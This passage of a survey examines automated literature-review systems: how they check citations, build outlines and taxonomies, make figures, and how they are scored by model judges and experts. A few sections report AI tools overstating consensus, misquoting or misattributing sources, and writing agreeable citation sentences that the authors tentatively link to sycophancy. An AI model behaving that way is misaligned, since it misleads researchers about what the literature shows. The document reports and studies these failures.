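SurveyWeave checks claims against the full text of the cited papers, starting with the results that comparisons depend on. The helper agents that do this cost $0.81 of the $27.82 spent on an average review. When Zhang and colleagues stopped the agent responsible for the papers from reviewing the others' work, the combined evidence score fell from 97.8 to 90.1. It fell almost as far, to 90.9, when they kept that agent's checks but removed the outline agent's reviews. The gain may therefore come from repeated revision in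 general rather than from checking claims.

DeepSurvey checks citations twice. It assigns each section a set of papers before writing, then compares every new paragraph with that set. If it finds an error, it records the error for the next attempt and rewrites the paragraph. Later, a planning agent sends other agents to reread notes and source passages, criticise the draft and revise it. The finished reviews had a citation recall of 63%, meaning that more than a third of cited sentences lacked full support, and a precision of 57%. SurveyForge, the best of the four other systems tested, had a recall of 50% and a precision of 42%.

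Yang and colleagues removed parts of the system in turn to see what each contributed:

| Version of DeepSurvey | Citation recall | Citation precision | Citations that databases recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 63.0% | 56.9% | 99.6% |
| Without planned writing and paragraph checks | 59.3% | 50.9% | 61.0% |
| Without later revision | 61.3% | 53.7% | 99.4% |
| With a simple review-and-revise loop instead | 59.1% | 51.1% | 100% |
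| With a fixed database instead of its own search | 44.7% | 40.6% | 97.0% |

The version that scored 61.0%, down from 99.6%, lacked the outline and the assignment of papers to sections as well as the paragraph checks, so the checks may not account for the whole drop. The figure also counts badly formatted citations as false, so not all of the missing 39% were fabricated. The later revision added about two points of recall and three of precision, while the simple loop did worse than no revision.

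Replacing DeepSurvey's search weakened its citations' support for the text far more than removing either kind of check did. A checker can reject a poor citation, but the system has nothing better to cite if it never found a paper that supports the sentence.

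## Outlines and synthesis: from summaries to an account of a field

A review can describe every paper correctly and still not explain the field. Readers also need to know which approaches compete, where results conflict and how strong the evidence is. Models summarise single papers well but have trouble combining several into an analysis, according to *LLMs for Academic Workflows* (2026). The paper describes AI-written reviews that pile up superficial summaries, particularly when the model has a large context window and can read more papers at once.

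Most review systems try to prevent this by planning before they write. They group the papers, build an outline and assign papers to its sections.

### Building the outline

The outline largely determines which papers the review compares. Suppose a system has collected 300 papers on detecting machine-written text. If it organises them by type of detector, watermarks and classifiers get separate sections, and the studies of evasion are scattered across both. If it organises them by type of attack, a reader can easily see how well every detector works on reworded text, but has to piece together how each detector works from several sections.

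DeepSurvey keeps a single outline rather than merging separate drafts as AutoSurvey does. Yang and colleagues give the model the current outline with each new batch and instruct it to add, merge or revise sections. SurveyForge shows the model outlines of human-written reviews on similar topics, taken from an index of 12,756. In *STRUCTSURVEY* (2026), the planning model can query the literature through structured functions. The system's reviews were longer and more detailed than SurveyForge's. The paper attributes this mainly to the outlines, although these had only slightly more main sections (6.03 on average against 5.67).

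SurveyWeave goes further than these systems and divides the work among three agents. The Paper agent manages the collected papers, the Outline agent manages the outline, and the Survey agent manages the text. During the search, GPT-6 Luna gives each relevant paper one to three concept tags with short definitions. The program then turns the definitions into vectors and merges similar tags into at most 200 clusters. It names each cluster after its most common tag and counts the core papers in it, which gives the Outline agent a rough measure of how much work exists on each concept.

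Helper agents also give the Outline agent two reports, one based on the web and one on earlier reviews. Both cover the field's central concepts, mechanisms and the disputed boundaries between its sub-areas. The Outline agent then drafts three outlines, each with a different organising principle, such as the methods used or the successive generations of a technique. Another helper compares what each outline makes clear and what it obscures. The Outline agent chooses one principle, adds useful parts of the other outlines, and orders the sections so that later ones can build on earlier ones.

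Even good outlines may differ from those of human authors. *SurveyAgent-HKA* (2026) compares the headings that several systems produced with those of human reviews, using F1, a score that combines precision and recall. The best system in computer science scored 38.5% for main sections and 33.4% for subsections. Systems matched human headings more closely in medicine, where many reviews follow a standard structure. The low scores in computer science may therefore mean only that authors have more freedom there.

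### Assigning papers and writing the text

Once SurveyWeave has an outline, the Paper agent assigns papers to each section. It treats a section as thin if fewer than about three papers address its subject directly, or if the section is meant to make a comparison that its papers can't support. For a thin section, the agent looks further down its ranking of candidates, as far as the 90th paper. If that doesn't help, the Outline agent cuts the section, merges it with another, narrows it or keeps it short. AutoSurvey has no such step and writes every section in its outline.

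The Survey agent then plans which questions and comparisons the review should cover and writes a short trial draft, which exposes repetition between sections before the full text exists. Helpers then write the main sections in order, and each can read all the finished earlier sections. AutoSurvey drafts its subsections in parallel, so it can only deal with repetition afterwards.

The three agents also check one another's work. For example, if the Survey agent finds that two sections overlap, it asks the Outline agent to revise the outline. The Paper agent then reassigns the papers, and the Survey agent rewrites the affected sections. When the literature review is complete, all three agents list problems in a shared record and explain why each one matters to a reader. The Survey agent fixes the problems, and the agent that raised each one decides whether the fix is good enough. This repeats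 for up to three rounds while major problems remain.

Zhang and colleagues tested the value of these reviews by removing some of them. A model judge scored the results out of 100:

| Version of SurveyWeave | Synthesis | Coverage | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 91.0 | 91.3 | 88.5 |
| No reviews between agents | 88.1 | 88.4 | 84.0 |
| Outline agent works once, without reviews | 82.5 | 86.7 | 82.5 |
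| Paper agent only collects and assigns papers | 83.6 | 84.0 | 81.8 |

The synthesis score fell by 8.5 points without the Outline agent's reviews and revisions, but by only 2.9 points when none of the agents reviewed one another. If each agent's reviews helped independently, removing all of them should have lowered the score most. Chance may explain this result, because the test was probably small. All its scores for new insight and presentation fit multiples of 1.25, as averages over five topics would. The complete system scored highest on every measure, so the reviews probably help, but the 8.5-point drop is not a reliable estimate of how much.

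The comparison with other systems, which covered 36 topics, also suggests that the extra planning has a modest effect on synthesis. The judge combined three scores, one for how many of the relationships and trade-offs in human reviews also appear in the machine's review, one for the machine review's reasoning, and one for its criticism of the evidence.

| System | Expected relationships | Reasoning | Critical appraisal | Synthesis |
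|---|---|---|---|---|
| SurveyWeave | 77.8 | 97.9 | 100.0 | 90.4 |
| SurveyForge | 76.9 | 98.6 | 99.3 | 90.1 |
| TargetedRAG | 81.8 | 88.2 | 99.3 | 88.4 |
| AutoSurvey | 66.2 | 97.2 | 99.3 | 85.3 |
| Codex | 76.7 | 84.7 | 99.3 | 85.2 |
| SurveyAgent-HKA | 62.5 | 86.8 | 97.2 | 79.7 |

TargetedRAG writes the whole review in a single call to the model, with no outline stage or reviewing agents, yet it covered more of the expected relationships than SurveyWeave. But it used papers that SurveyWeave had collected, so a good collection may matter more for synthesis than elaborate planning.

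SurveyForge scored highest for new insight (84.5), followed by AutoSurvey (78.6) and SurveyWeave (78.0). SurveyForge's lead is surprising because the score mostly rewards organising the field in ways that go beyond earlier reviews, and SurveyForge models its outlines on earlier reviews.

The scores for critical appraisal are so close to 100 that they hardly distinguish the systems. GPT-6.1 Sol, which wrote the reviews, also judged their reasoning and critical appraisal. Three co-authors of the paper rated some of SurveyWeave's reviews and still found structural problems. Their most common complaints included missing transitions, abrupt changes of topic and the order of sections.

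### Organising a fixed set of papers

When a system writes a review from a topic, poor organisation may simply result from a poor search. TaxoBench therefore tests organisation separately from search. Zhang and colleagues gave models the exact papers classified in the 72 human reviews. The models received the titles and abstracts, with extra summaries in some runs, and sorted the papers into a tree of categories and subcategories.

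The models' trees were flatter than the human ones. Across 70 runs, their average depth ranged from 2.99 to 3.97 levels, compared with 4.86 for the published trees. The topic itself counts as a level, so a three-level tree corresponds to an ordinary review with sections and subsections. All 72 reviews included a figure of their classification, and their authors had probably put more work into it than most authors do. But two people who built trees for ten of the reviews, under the same requirements as the models, also averaged 4.60 and 4.70 levels.

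Asking for more levels did not solve the problem. When the prompt specified a depth, GPT-5 matched the average human depth, but 66.7% of its lowest-level categories then contained a single paper, compared with 17.0% in the published trees. Models also differ in how finely they divide a field. GPT-5.6 Sol used 28.3 lowest-level categories on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro used 11.0, while the human authors used 14.0.

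It is harder to say whether the models put the right papers together. Zhang and colleagues measured this with the adjusted Rand index, which takes every pair of papers and checks whether two classifications agree on keeping the pair together or apart:

adjusted Rand index = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (maximum agreement − agreement expected by chance)

Identical groupings score 1 and random ones score about 0. On the ten reviews that two people also classified, the models' groupings scored 0.36 against the published ones, while the two people's groupings scored 0.23 against each other. A modest score therefore doesn't show that a model grouped the papers badly, because competent people disagree even more.

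Another measure compares the category names on the way from the topic down to each paper:

score for a paper = 1 / (1 + cost)

Each missing level adds 1 to the penalty, and each pair of differing names adds at most 1. If the human path has five names and the model's has three, the penalty is at least 2, so the score can't exceed 0.33 even if all three names match exactly. After Zhang and colleagues corrected for depth, the two people still scored higher than the models on all ten reviews, and beat a leading model by an average of 13.27 percentage points.

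That gap mostly concerns the choice of categories. When Zhang and colleagues kept the human categories but shuffled the papers among them at random, the resulting trees still scored 77%, while the models' trees scored 38% to 42%. They warn in *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* that the measure is very sensitive to depth and wording. TaxoBench provides good evidence that models build flatter trees with different categories, but it can't show whether a reader would learn less from those trees.

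### Reading 102 articles

The study of the Spanish plume tested reading and synthesis without relying on a model judge. Al Kalbani and colleagues gave Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM the PDFs of all 102 articles, with no web access. Each tool filled in a database with one row per article and 17 columns for details such as how the article uses the term, what evidence it offers and a supporting quotation.

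All three tools recognised the 18 articles that discuss the plume substantially. However, they also put many of the 84 passing mentions in that group:

| Tool | Central articles recognised, of 18 | Passing mentions misclassified, of 84 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 18 | 66 (79%) | 0.21 |
| NotebookLM | 18 | 65 (77%) | 0.22 |
| Claude Code | 18 | 34 (40%) | 0.35 |

Perfect recall means little for Codex and NotebookLM, because a tool that labelled every article as substantial would also have recognised all 18, with a precision of 18 / 102, or 0.18. An author who trusted these databases would greatly overestimate how deeply the literature discusses the plume.

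The tools also made different kinds of errors on details. Seven articles mention a prefrontal trough, an area of low pressure ahead of a cold front. Codex identified one of them with no false positives, NotebookLM identified six with 33 false positives, and Claude Code identified four with ten. Al Kalbani and colleagues counted every difference from their own database as an error, so some of these errors could be defensible readings.

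Quotations were much more accurate. A script searched the PDFs for every quotation in the databases. Codex gave 100, all word for word and on the page it named. Claude Code gave 101, also all word for word, but named the wrong page for three. NotebookLM gave 101, altered the wording of seven, and named the wrong page for 52 of the other 94. For Codex and Claude Code, copying a passage correctly was easier than judging what role it played in the article.

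### Two experts read the syntheses

The same three tools then wrote a critical synthesis of the 102 articles, organised around ten themes. The prompt required a source and page for every claim, banned outside knowledge, and allowed the tools to call something a consensus only if the articles demonstrated it. It also directed the tools to several problems the human review had identified, so they did not have to find these themselves.

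David Schultz, the human review's lead author, and Alexandra Anderson-Frey, an expert on severe storms who had not worked on that review, rated the texts without knowing which tool had written which. They scored each theme from 1 to 5 on five criteria, including veracity (accuracy) and insight.

| Expert | Tool | Veracity | Insight | Average of all five criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schultz | Claude Code | 4.3 | 4.2 | 4.32 |
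| Schultz | NotebookLM | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.68 |
| Schultz | Codex | 3.7 | 3.2 | 3.34 |
| Anderson-Frey | Codex | 3.8 | 2.4 | 2.92 |
| Anderson-Frey | Claude Code | 3.6 | 2.5 | 2.82 |
| Anderson-Frey | NotebookLM | 3.7 | 2.3 | 2.78 |

Veracity scored higher than insight in all six cases. Al Kalbani and colleagues conclude that the tools reported the literature accurately but did not synthesise it. Anderson-Frey's scores support this conclusion, and she called the texts "fine, but quite uninsightful". Schultz's scores support it less, because he gave Claude Code 4.2 for insight, almost as high as its score for veracity.

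The experts also disagreed about which tool was best. Schultz clearly preferred Claude Code and put Codex last, while Anderson-Frey put Codex slightly ahead of the other two. They gave the same score in 24% of cases, close to the 20% expected if both had picked scores from 1 to 5 at random. Schultz may have been too close to the subject, since he was comparing the texts with a review he had led. The test had only one text per tool and two readers who disagreed this much, so it can't show which tool to use.

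Al Kalbani and colleagues partly blame the low insight scores on their own prompt, which penalised unsupported statements but did not reward justified interpretation. The prompt included a label for inferences across articles but did not define it, and both experts found the labels unclear. A different prompt might well have produced bolder texts.

The answers on future research support this explanation. Codex and Claude Code inferred gaps that no single article had stated, such as the lack of a clear test for whether a weather event counts as a Spanish plume. Several of their proposals resembled those in the human review, which the tools had not seen. NotebookLM only repeated gaps that authors had already named. So at least two of the tools could reason across articles when the question required it.

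All three tools overstated agreement on the theme that asked where the literature agrees. NotebookLM claimed "absolute consensus", although the prompt had explicitly warned against this, and Schultz noted that the other two tools also became unusually confident. The wording of the question may have contributed, since it asked the tools to find agreement.

Some errors would be hard for a non-expert to notice. One text described the plume as warm and moist, but in the original 1968 definition it is warm, dry air above a moist layer. A citation check would have passed the sentence, because several of the articles describe the plume the same way. Another text confused the abbreviation for a layer of warm air that suppresses storms with the one for a different quantity. NotebookLM also attributed a quotation to an article when the words came from a referee's comment on the manuscript.

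### What the tools cited from identical files

Every tool had the same 102 PDFs, so the three texts also show how models choose references when they don't have to find papers or get access to them. The median publication year of the articles in the collection is 2015.

| Tool | Length in words | Articles cited | Central articles cited, of 18 | Median year of cited articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
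| Codex | 3,919 | 27 | 13 | 2012 |
| NotebookLM | 3,624 | 41 | 16 | 2016 |
| Claude Code | 7,480 | 79 | 18 | 2017 |

Claude Code cited all the central articles, but mainly because it cited most of the collection. Codex was more selective, with central articles making up 48% of its citations compared with 23% of Claude Code's, but it left out five of them. Of the 14 central articles that use the plume in a wider argument, Codex cited seven of the eight from before 2020 but only two of the six from 2020 or later.

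Codex's preference for older work can't be due to paywalls or an outdated database. But the other two tools slightly favoured newer articles, and each tool wrote only one text, so this is not evidence that models generally prefer older papers. NotebookLM cited the oldest and newest articles more often than those in between, which resembles the "missing middle" that Poe and Dryer describe. Here, the tool could reach the articles, so the gap arose when it selected which ones to cite.

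The choice of papers can also change the argument of a review. In *Writing literature reviews with AI*, four researchers gave the same model the same prompt with two different selections from 280 papers on food systems, which overlapped by only 20%. The model wrote a mainstream and politically neutral review from the papers it had selected itself. Its review was critical and attentive to power when it used the researchers' selection, which included more work from outside the dominant Western research community. The researchers hadn't asked for either perspective. This is a single qualitative comparison, but it shows that a reader can't judge the balance of a review from its text alone.

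### How disagreement gets lost

A review can also overstate agreement in its individual citation sentences. Liu and colleagues asked six models to replace citation sentences in conference papers and found that the models criticised and contrasted less than the human authors. Contrasting sentences made up 19% of the humans' sentences and 10.7% to 17.2% of the models'. Five of the six models also wrote more supporting sentences than the humans. GPT-5.1 had the highest share, at 41%, compared with 21% for humans.

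When the human sentence contrasted with the cited work, the model's replacement also did so in 34.6% to 50.6% of cases and supported the work instead in 12.5% to 31.1%. The opposite change, from support to contrast, happened in only 3.6% to 7.6% of cases. Part of that difference is expected, because models that write many supporting sentences will put some of them where humans were critical. The low overall share of contrasting sentences is therefore more informative.

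A model judge classified the sentences, so Liu and colleagues also had three people label a sample. The shift appeared in their labels too, so it is not just an artifact of the judge. In the 77 gaps that GPT-5.1 had filled, the majority vote classed 26% of the human-written sentences as contrasting and 37% as supporting, compared with 18% and 55% of GPT-5.1's sentences.

The models saw little of each paper and may have written agreeable sentences because they couldn't tell what the author wanted to argue. But GPT-5.1 wrote about as few contrasting sentences when it was given the whole paragraph and the paper's abstract. Liu and colleagues suggest the cause may be related to sycophancy, models' tendency to be too agreeable, but they did not test this.

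These results come from single sentences in papers on natural language processing, and several of the models are now old. "Contrasting" also covers sentences that only introduce a competing method, so not all of the missing sentences are criticism. A review system given the conflicting papers might do better, but it would first have to detect the conflict.

Zeevi, Jensen and Strome (2026), in *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation*, tested whether models can find the best-supported answer when evidence conflicts. They created logic puzzles whose conditions could not all be true at once. One answer satisfied the most conditions, while another satisfied fewer but fitted what a biologist would expect. When the conditions appeared as plain logic, GPT-5.6 Sol found the best-supported answer in 90% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 96%. When the researchers rewrote the same conditions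 as reports from different laboratories, Claude Opus 5 often chose the answer a biologist would expect instead. GPT-5.6 Sol was less sensitive to the change.

The models could evidently handle the logic, so their difficulty was recognising which findings to compare and how they conflicted. A review system might therefore catch more conflicts if it first compared each study's measurements and conditions in a table, though the experiment did not test this.

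## Figures and tables: absent, reused or generated

Visuals in a review can show how a field divides into approaches (usually a tree diagram), when each approach appeared (a timeline) or how methods compare on the same properties (a table). A table of each study's measurements and conditions would help readers because a dozen methods are hard to compare from paragraphs. In a review of software that detects machine-written text, a table could list each detector's test data, its accuracy and its accuracy after the text is reworded. A blank cell would show that nobody had reported testing that detector on reworded text, which is easy to miss in prose.

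A review without figures and tables loses more in some fields than in others. *SurveyLens* gives figure and table counts for 1,000 human-written reviews, 100 from each of ten fields. The reviews average 5.7 figures and 4.7 tables, but physics reviews average 13.3 figures and sociology reviews 1.4. Computer science reviews have the most tables, with an average of 8.7.

*MVSS* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 80% of reviews on language models from 2021 to 2025 include a tree-shaped classification, and that more than 99% of readers in its user studies tend to look at trees or tables before the text. The second figure seems too high for readers in general. But if even half do this, a wrong diagram is a serious error because it shapes how they read the text.

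### Where the visuals come from

Review systems get their visuals mainly by filling in templates, copying figures from cited papers, writing drawing code or using an image generator. Some combine several of these methods.

In SurveyX, a language model fills in extraction templates from structured notes on the papers. Liang and colleagues paired each template with a script that turns the extracted values into one kind of figure or table. This makes the layout reliable, but the model can still extract a wrong value, and the system can make only the kinds of figure and table that someone has written a script for. Liang and colleagues scored the text, the citations and the relevance of the references, but not the figures and tables.

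SurveyX also copies figures. It uses a model that can read images to search the cited papers for a figure that supports each subsection. *InteractiveSurvey* (Wen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler method that relies on captions. The system extracts figures and tables from the cited papers and compares their captions with sentences in the new review. If a caption is similar enough to a sentence, the system inserts the figure or table with a citation.

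A copied figure has presumably been checked by its authors. But they made it for their own paper, so it may use symbols that the review never defines or give their own method the most space. A matching caption shows only that the figure is on the right subject. Figures in research papers also rarely compare a whole field, so a copied one seldom provides the classification or comparison that a review needs.

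Copying figures can also infringe copyright. To avoid this, Wen and colleagues search only arXiv, and users can upload other papers themselves. But arXiv offers several licences, and its standard one lets arXiv distribute a paper without giving anyone else permission to republish the figures. Citing the paper does not replace that permission. This probably matters little for private reading, but an author who wants to publish the review would need to check the licence of every copied figure.

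Some systems have the model write a figure as code. The model lists the boxes, labels and arrows, and another program arranges them on the page. InteractiveSurvey draws a diagram of the review's outline this way, using a program called Graphviz. TargetedRAG's model can write drawing commands in LaTeX, the typesetting language of most computer science papers. Anyone who spots a wrong label can correct it by editing one line. But the model doesn't see the finished drawing unless the system shows it. TargetedRAG makes only one call to its model, so the model can't detect overlapping labels.

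SurveyWeave makes its figures with an image generator. Zhang and colleagues instruct it to plan at least two figures and two tables, which it makes after drafting the main sections. For each figure, a helper agent studies examples redrawn from published reviews, then writes a brief and three prompts. After the agent in charge of the text approves the concept, the image model generates three candidates, using up to four example images for each. The helper chooses one for accuracy, clarity and visual quality, and fixes any defects by generating a new image from it. Other agents check the underlying facts against the full text of the papers and inspect the visuals on the finished pages.

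The average SurveyWeave review had 3.2 figures and 3.8 tables, and took 19.5 calls to the image model. The system generated three candidates for each figure, which accounts for 9.6 of those calls. The rest, about half, went to repairs, new attempts or figures that the agents dropped. The figures cost $3.23 per review, or about a dollar each. An image generator can produce illustrations that would be tedious to code, but correcting one label means generating the whole picture again, which may change something that was right.

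### Making the tree and tables first

SurveyX and SurveyWeave make their visuals after drafting the text, whereas MVSS builds its comparison tables first. MVSS collects papers on the topic and builds a tree of concepts, attaching supporting papers to each branch. Over several rounds, it removes duplicate branches, moves misplaced ones and reassigns papers. It then builds the tables, each tied to one part of the tree, so watermarking methods and classifiers, for example, would get separate tables. Next, it drafts several outlines, uses a model to choose one and writes the text. Finally, it checks for contradictions between the tree, the tables and the text.

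This order should make the visuals and the text more consistent, but a mistake in the tree can affect everything else. Another weakness is that MVSS fills the tables from titles, abstracts and other short descriptions of the papers. An abstract usually reports a method's best results and often omits the conditions under which it fails, which a reader choosing between detectors would most need to know.

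Liu and colleagues tested MVSS on 76 computer science topics. Three model judges scored the reviews from 1 to 5 for coverage, structure and relevance, and the table gives the averages:

| Judge | MVSS | Best other system | Human-written reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.71 | 4.55 (AutoSurvey) | 4.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.81 | 4.80 (SurveyG) | 4.84 |
| DeepSeek | 4.50 | 4.22 (AutoSurvey) | 4.72 |

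MVSS had the highest average score from each of the three judges, though its lead was only 0.01 with Gemini. GPT-4o scored MVSS only slightly higher for structure (4.80) than SurveyG (4.76), which organises papers by a citation graph, although Liu and colleagues attribute MVSS's lead mainly to structure. The averages are also little evidence of how much trees and tables help a reader, since AutoSurvey came second with two judges and its program has no step for making either.

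### Counting figures and tables

*SurveyLens* also compares the number of visuals in machine-written reviews with the number in human-written ones. Eleven systems wrote reviews on 100 topics from the ten fields. A value of 1.0 means parity with the human reviews:

| System | Figures | Tables | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| SurveyX | 0.52 | 0.32 | 2.16 |
| AutoSurvey | 0.11 | 0.02 | 4.00 |
| InteractiveSurvey | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.39 |
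| Qwen Deep Research | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| LLM×MapReduce-V2 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.37 |

Of the automated systems, SurveyX made by far the most figures, but only about half as many as human authors, in reviews with more than twice as many words as theirs. If the human reviews on these topics had the usual 5.7 figures, SurveyX averaged about three per review and Gemini Deep Research one for every eight or nine reviews.

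The smallest values are not precise enough to rank the systems. AutoSurvey writes only text, yet it scored 0.11, or more than half a figure per review. Perhaps the software that extracted the reviews from PDFs labeled something else as a figure, or the model typed a placeholder for one. InteractiveSurvey scored 0.05, although its outline diagram alone should have given it about 1 / 5.7, or 0.18. Either the diagram was missing from most of the reviews or it was not counted.

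The low numbers for deep research agents may partly reflect their instructions. *SurveyLens* asked them for headings, references and a list of topics to cover, but did not mention figures or tables. But even when Sun and colleagues asked OpenAI's Deep Research for "diagrams, tables, or figures where useful", it averaged only 0.6 figures and 0.6 tables per review, compared with 9.80 and 5.45 in human-written reviews on the same topics.

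The underlying model can matter even more. LLM×MapReduce-V2, a fixed pipeline that draws diagrams from code, made 10.95 tables per review in the test by Sun and colleagues, about twice as many as human authors did. It made almost none in *SurveyLens*. Sun and colleagues ran it with a Gemini model on computer science topics, while *SurveyLens* used a fairly small Qwen model and topics from ten fields.

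### When more tables don't mean a better review

A long review has room for more visuals than a short one, so Sun and colleagues also adjust for length. They call the result "richness":

richness = 100,000 × (figures + tables) / characters of text

A review with six figures and four tables in 100,000 characters has a richness of 100,000 × 10 / 100,000 = 10. If the system pads the text to 200,000 characters but keeps the same ten visuals, richness falls to 5.

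LLM×MapReduce-V2 shows the effect of this adjustment. It produced 15.05 visuals per review, almost as many as the human authors' 15.25, but its richness was 5.04, compared with 11.68 for the human reviews, because its text was more than twice as long. The human reviews had more than twice as many figures, while the machine's had twice as many tables, which are easier for a language model to produce because they consist of text.

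Adjusting for length can also make a system look better than it is. In *SurveyLens*, Qwen Deep Research made about a quarter as many tables as human authors, but its reviews were less than a quarter as long, so it used slightly more tables relative to length. That higher rate does little to help a reader who needs a full comparison of the field.

Neither measure depends on what the visuals contain. Ten tables that repeat the paragraphs above them count as much as ten that compare methods, and a wrong diagram counts as much as a correct one.

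### Systems that cannot draw and systems that draw badly

Zhang and colleagues scored the usefulness of the visuals as well. A model judge looked at each figure and table on the finished page, with its caption and the surrounding text, and then gave the whole review one rating from 0 to 4. A rating of 1 means that the visuals are mostly unhelpful or hard to interpret, and 3 means that they are faithful and useful but have some weaknesses. The judge also considered whether the review lacked a visual that it needed. Multiplying the rating by 25 gives a score out of 100:

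| System | How it makes visuals | Score |
|---|---|---|
| SurveyWeave | Image generator, plus tables | 75.7 |
| Codex | Its own tools, without image generation | 54.2 |
| Deep Academic Survey | Generated figures and tables | 46.4 |
| TargetedRAG | LaTeX drawing code, plus tables | 28.5 |
| InteractiveSurvey | Copied figures and an outline diagram | 25.9 |
| SurveyAgent-HKA | No step for visuals | 4.2 |
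| SurveyForge | No step for visuals | 2.1 |
| AutoSurvey | No step for visuals | 1.4 |

The bottom three systems cannot draw. The scoring rules give 0 to a review without figures or tables, so AutoSurvey's 1.4 could come from two of its 36 reviews receiving a rating of 1. That score does not measure whether the underlying model could have made a good figure. Codex ran on the same model and scored 54.2 because it had the tools to make figures and was free to use them. A developer could fix this in AutoSurvey by adding a drawing step.

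TargetedRAG could draw figures, but its average rating was only a little above 1. It had only titles and abstracts to work from, which may have hurt its factual accuracy, and it couldn't view the figures it drew, which may have hurt their layout. Codex could read full papers and compile its document before submitting it, which probably explains part of its lead. InteractiveSurvey's score is harder to interpret because its reviews came from an older model and covered only 28 of the 36 topics.

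SurveyWeave's lead over Codex should also be treated with some caution. Zhang and colleagues switched off Codex's image generation, so the comparison doesn't show what Codex could do with the same drawing tools. The judge was also the same model as SurveyWeave's helpers, so when the helpers chose among three candidates, they may have picked the one this judge would rate highest. A human reader might have chosen differently. The co-authors who rated SurveyWeave's reviews complained that some figures were too dense to read easily, although one called a figure "amazing".

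Lacking a drawing step noticeably lowers a system's overall score. SurveyWeave beat the runner-up, SurveyForge, by 6.2 points out of 100, but by only 3.2 points when Zhang and colleagues left out the score for figures and tables. In a second evaluation, they capped some marks for organisation and synthesis at 4 out of 5 if a long review mentioned no figures or tables. A text-only system can therefore lose marks for its analysis even if the analysis is good.

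### Errors inside a figure or table

A high usefulness score does not guarantee that a figure is correct. Zhang and colleagues' separate check of factual claims covers captions and readable tables, but apparently not the labels and arrows inside a picture. If a diagram wrongly showed a watermark detector as a kind of classifier, that check would probably miss the error. The usefulness rating includes faithfulness, but under the judge's instructions a conceptual diagram needs no matching figure in a cited paper. The judge could detect the error only by comparing the diagram with the text or with its own background knowledge.

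Tables are easier to check because each cell can carry a citation, but a table can mislead even when every cell is correct. Suppose one paper reports 95% accuracy for a detector on student essays, and another reports 88% for a second detector on reworded news articles. A table that lists only the names and percentages makes the first detector look better, although the second was tested on harder material. A column for the test data would at least show the difference, but a system that fills its tables from abstracts may not have the information to add one.

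## Scoring whole reviews: experts against automated judges

A review can have sound citations, a sensible outline and clear figures and still be of little use to a researcher. Some evaluators therefore score the whole text. They measure its overlap with a human-written review, have a language model grade it, check whether it answers a set of quiz questions, or ask experts to choose between two drafts. The results often conflict, most seriously over whether people or machines write better reviews.

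### Overlap with a human review

The simplest overlap score compares reference lists. *SurveyEval* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports it for two systems. SurveyX cited 77% of the references in the human reviews, and 75% of its own references also appeared in those reviews. For ScienceOne, a system from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the figures were 91% and 84%.

These figures are hard to reconcile with TaxoBench, where the best deep research agent found only about a quarter of the papers it was looking for. The most likely explanation is that SurveyX and ScienceOne received the exact title of the human review and could search the web, so they could find that review and copy its references. ScienceOne's lead also needs independent confirmation, because the paper's first author works at the institute that built ScienceOne.

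*SurveyLens* compares outlines and text as well as references. It splits both reviews into section titles, section texts and reference titles, turns each item into a vector, and pairs each machine item with at most one human item. It then combines precision and recall over the pairs that are similar enough. In the precision score, a machine item counts for less if it resembles another item in the same review:

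weight = exp(−λ × similarity to the most similar other item)

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty, which limits how much a system can gain by repeating itself. All 11 systems scored between 0.06 and 0.15 out of 1. A good review with a different structure would also score low, so these scores don't measure how far the systems are from human quality.

### Marks from a model judge

A model judge can mark a review without comparing it with a human one, but the marks may be too high to be useful. When Sun and colleagues tried this for SurveyBench, SurveyForge received 5 out of 5 on every measure. For content, AutoSurvey averaged 5.00, OpenAI's Deep Research averaged 4.97, and the human-written reviews came last with 4.94. When the judge marked each chapter separately, the human reviews fell to 4.67, while the three dedicated systems stayed at 4.96 or above. The human reviews lost the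 most marks for fluency and coherence.

Sun and colleagues then also showed the judge the human review and fixed the human review's score at 5. The four systems' content scores fell to between 4.03 and 4.42. This spreads the scores out enough to compare systems, but no system can score higher than the human review, even if it writes a better one.

*SurveyLens* instead gives the judge more specific criteria. For each of ten fields, a language model drew up a marking scheme from human-written reviews. Gemini 3 Pro then chose between pairs of reviews, and the researchers used its choices to decide how much each criterion should count. A fairly small model, Qwen3-30B, marked the reviews from 1 to 5. The table shows the results for six of the 11 systems, with their overlap scores:

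| System | Overall mark | Outline | Content | Overlap with human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 3.66 | 4.24 | 4.31 | 0.15 |
| SurveyForge | 3.47 | 4.48 | 3.95 | 0.10 |
| AutoSurvey | 3.45 | 4.11 | 3.67 | 0.06 |
| Qwen Deep Research | 3.14 | 2.78 | 4.30 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3-Max (ordinary model) | 2.47 | 2.03 | 4.30 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (ordinary model) | 2.40 | 2.30 | 3.73 | 0.13 |

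AutoSurvey had the third-highest mark but the lowest overlap of all 11 systems, probably in part because its reviews were repetitive and four times as long as human ones. Qwen3-Max received the same content mark as Qwen Deep Research, even though ordinary models scored very badly for references. A high content mark is therefore a poor guide to the evidence behind the text.

*SurveyLens* concludes that deep research agents are the only kind of system that does well in all ten fields. This is true of the two agents' average, but not of each agent. Qwen Deep Research scored below average in education, while AutoSurvey and SurveyForge scored above average in every field. The scores of these last two still varied by field, and AutoSurvey's ranged from 3.68 in medicine to 2.99 in psychology.

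To check the automated judge's marks, 29 experts with PhD-level training compared reviews in their own fields. Spearman's rank correlation measured how closely the judge's ranking of the systems matched the experts' ranking, with 1 meaning the same order, about 0 unrelated orders and −1 the reverse order. For outlines, the correlation in computer science was −0.13 when the judge gave only a general impression and 0.77 when it used the marking scheme. With the scheme, the correlation across the other nine fields was 0.90. The judge and the experts agreed much less about the text itself, and the experts also disagreed more with one another about it.

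### Quizzes answered from the review

Sun and colleagues also tested whether readers could find what they needed in a review. A program retrieves the passages most relevant to a question, and a language model answers from those passages alone. The answer scores zero if the passages don't support it.

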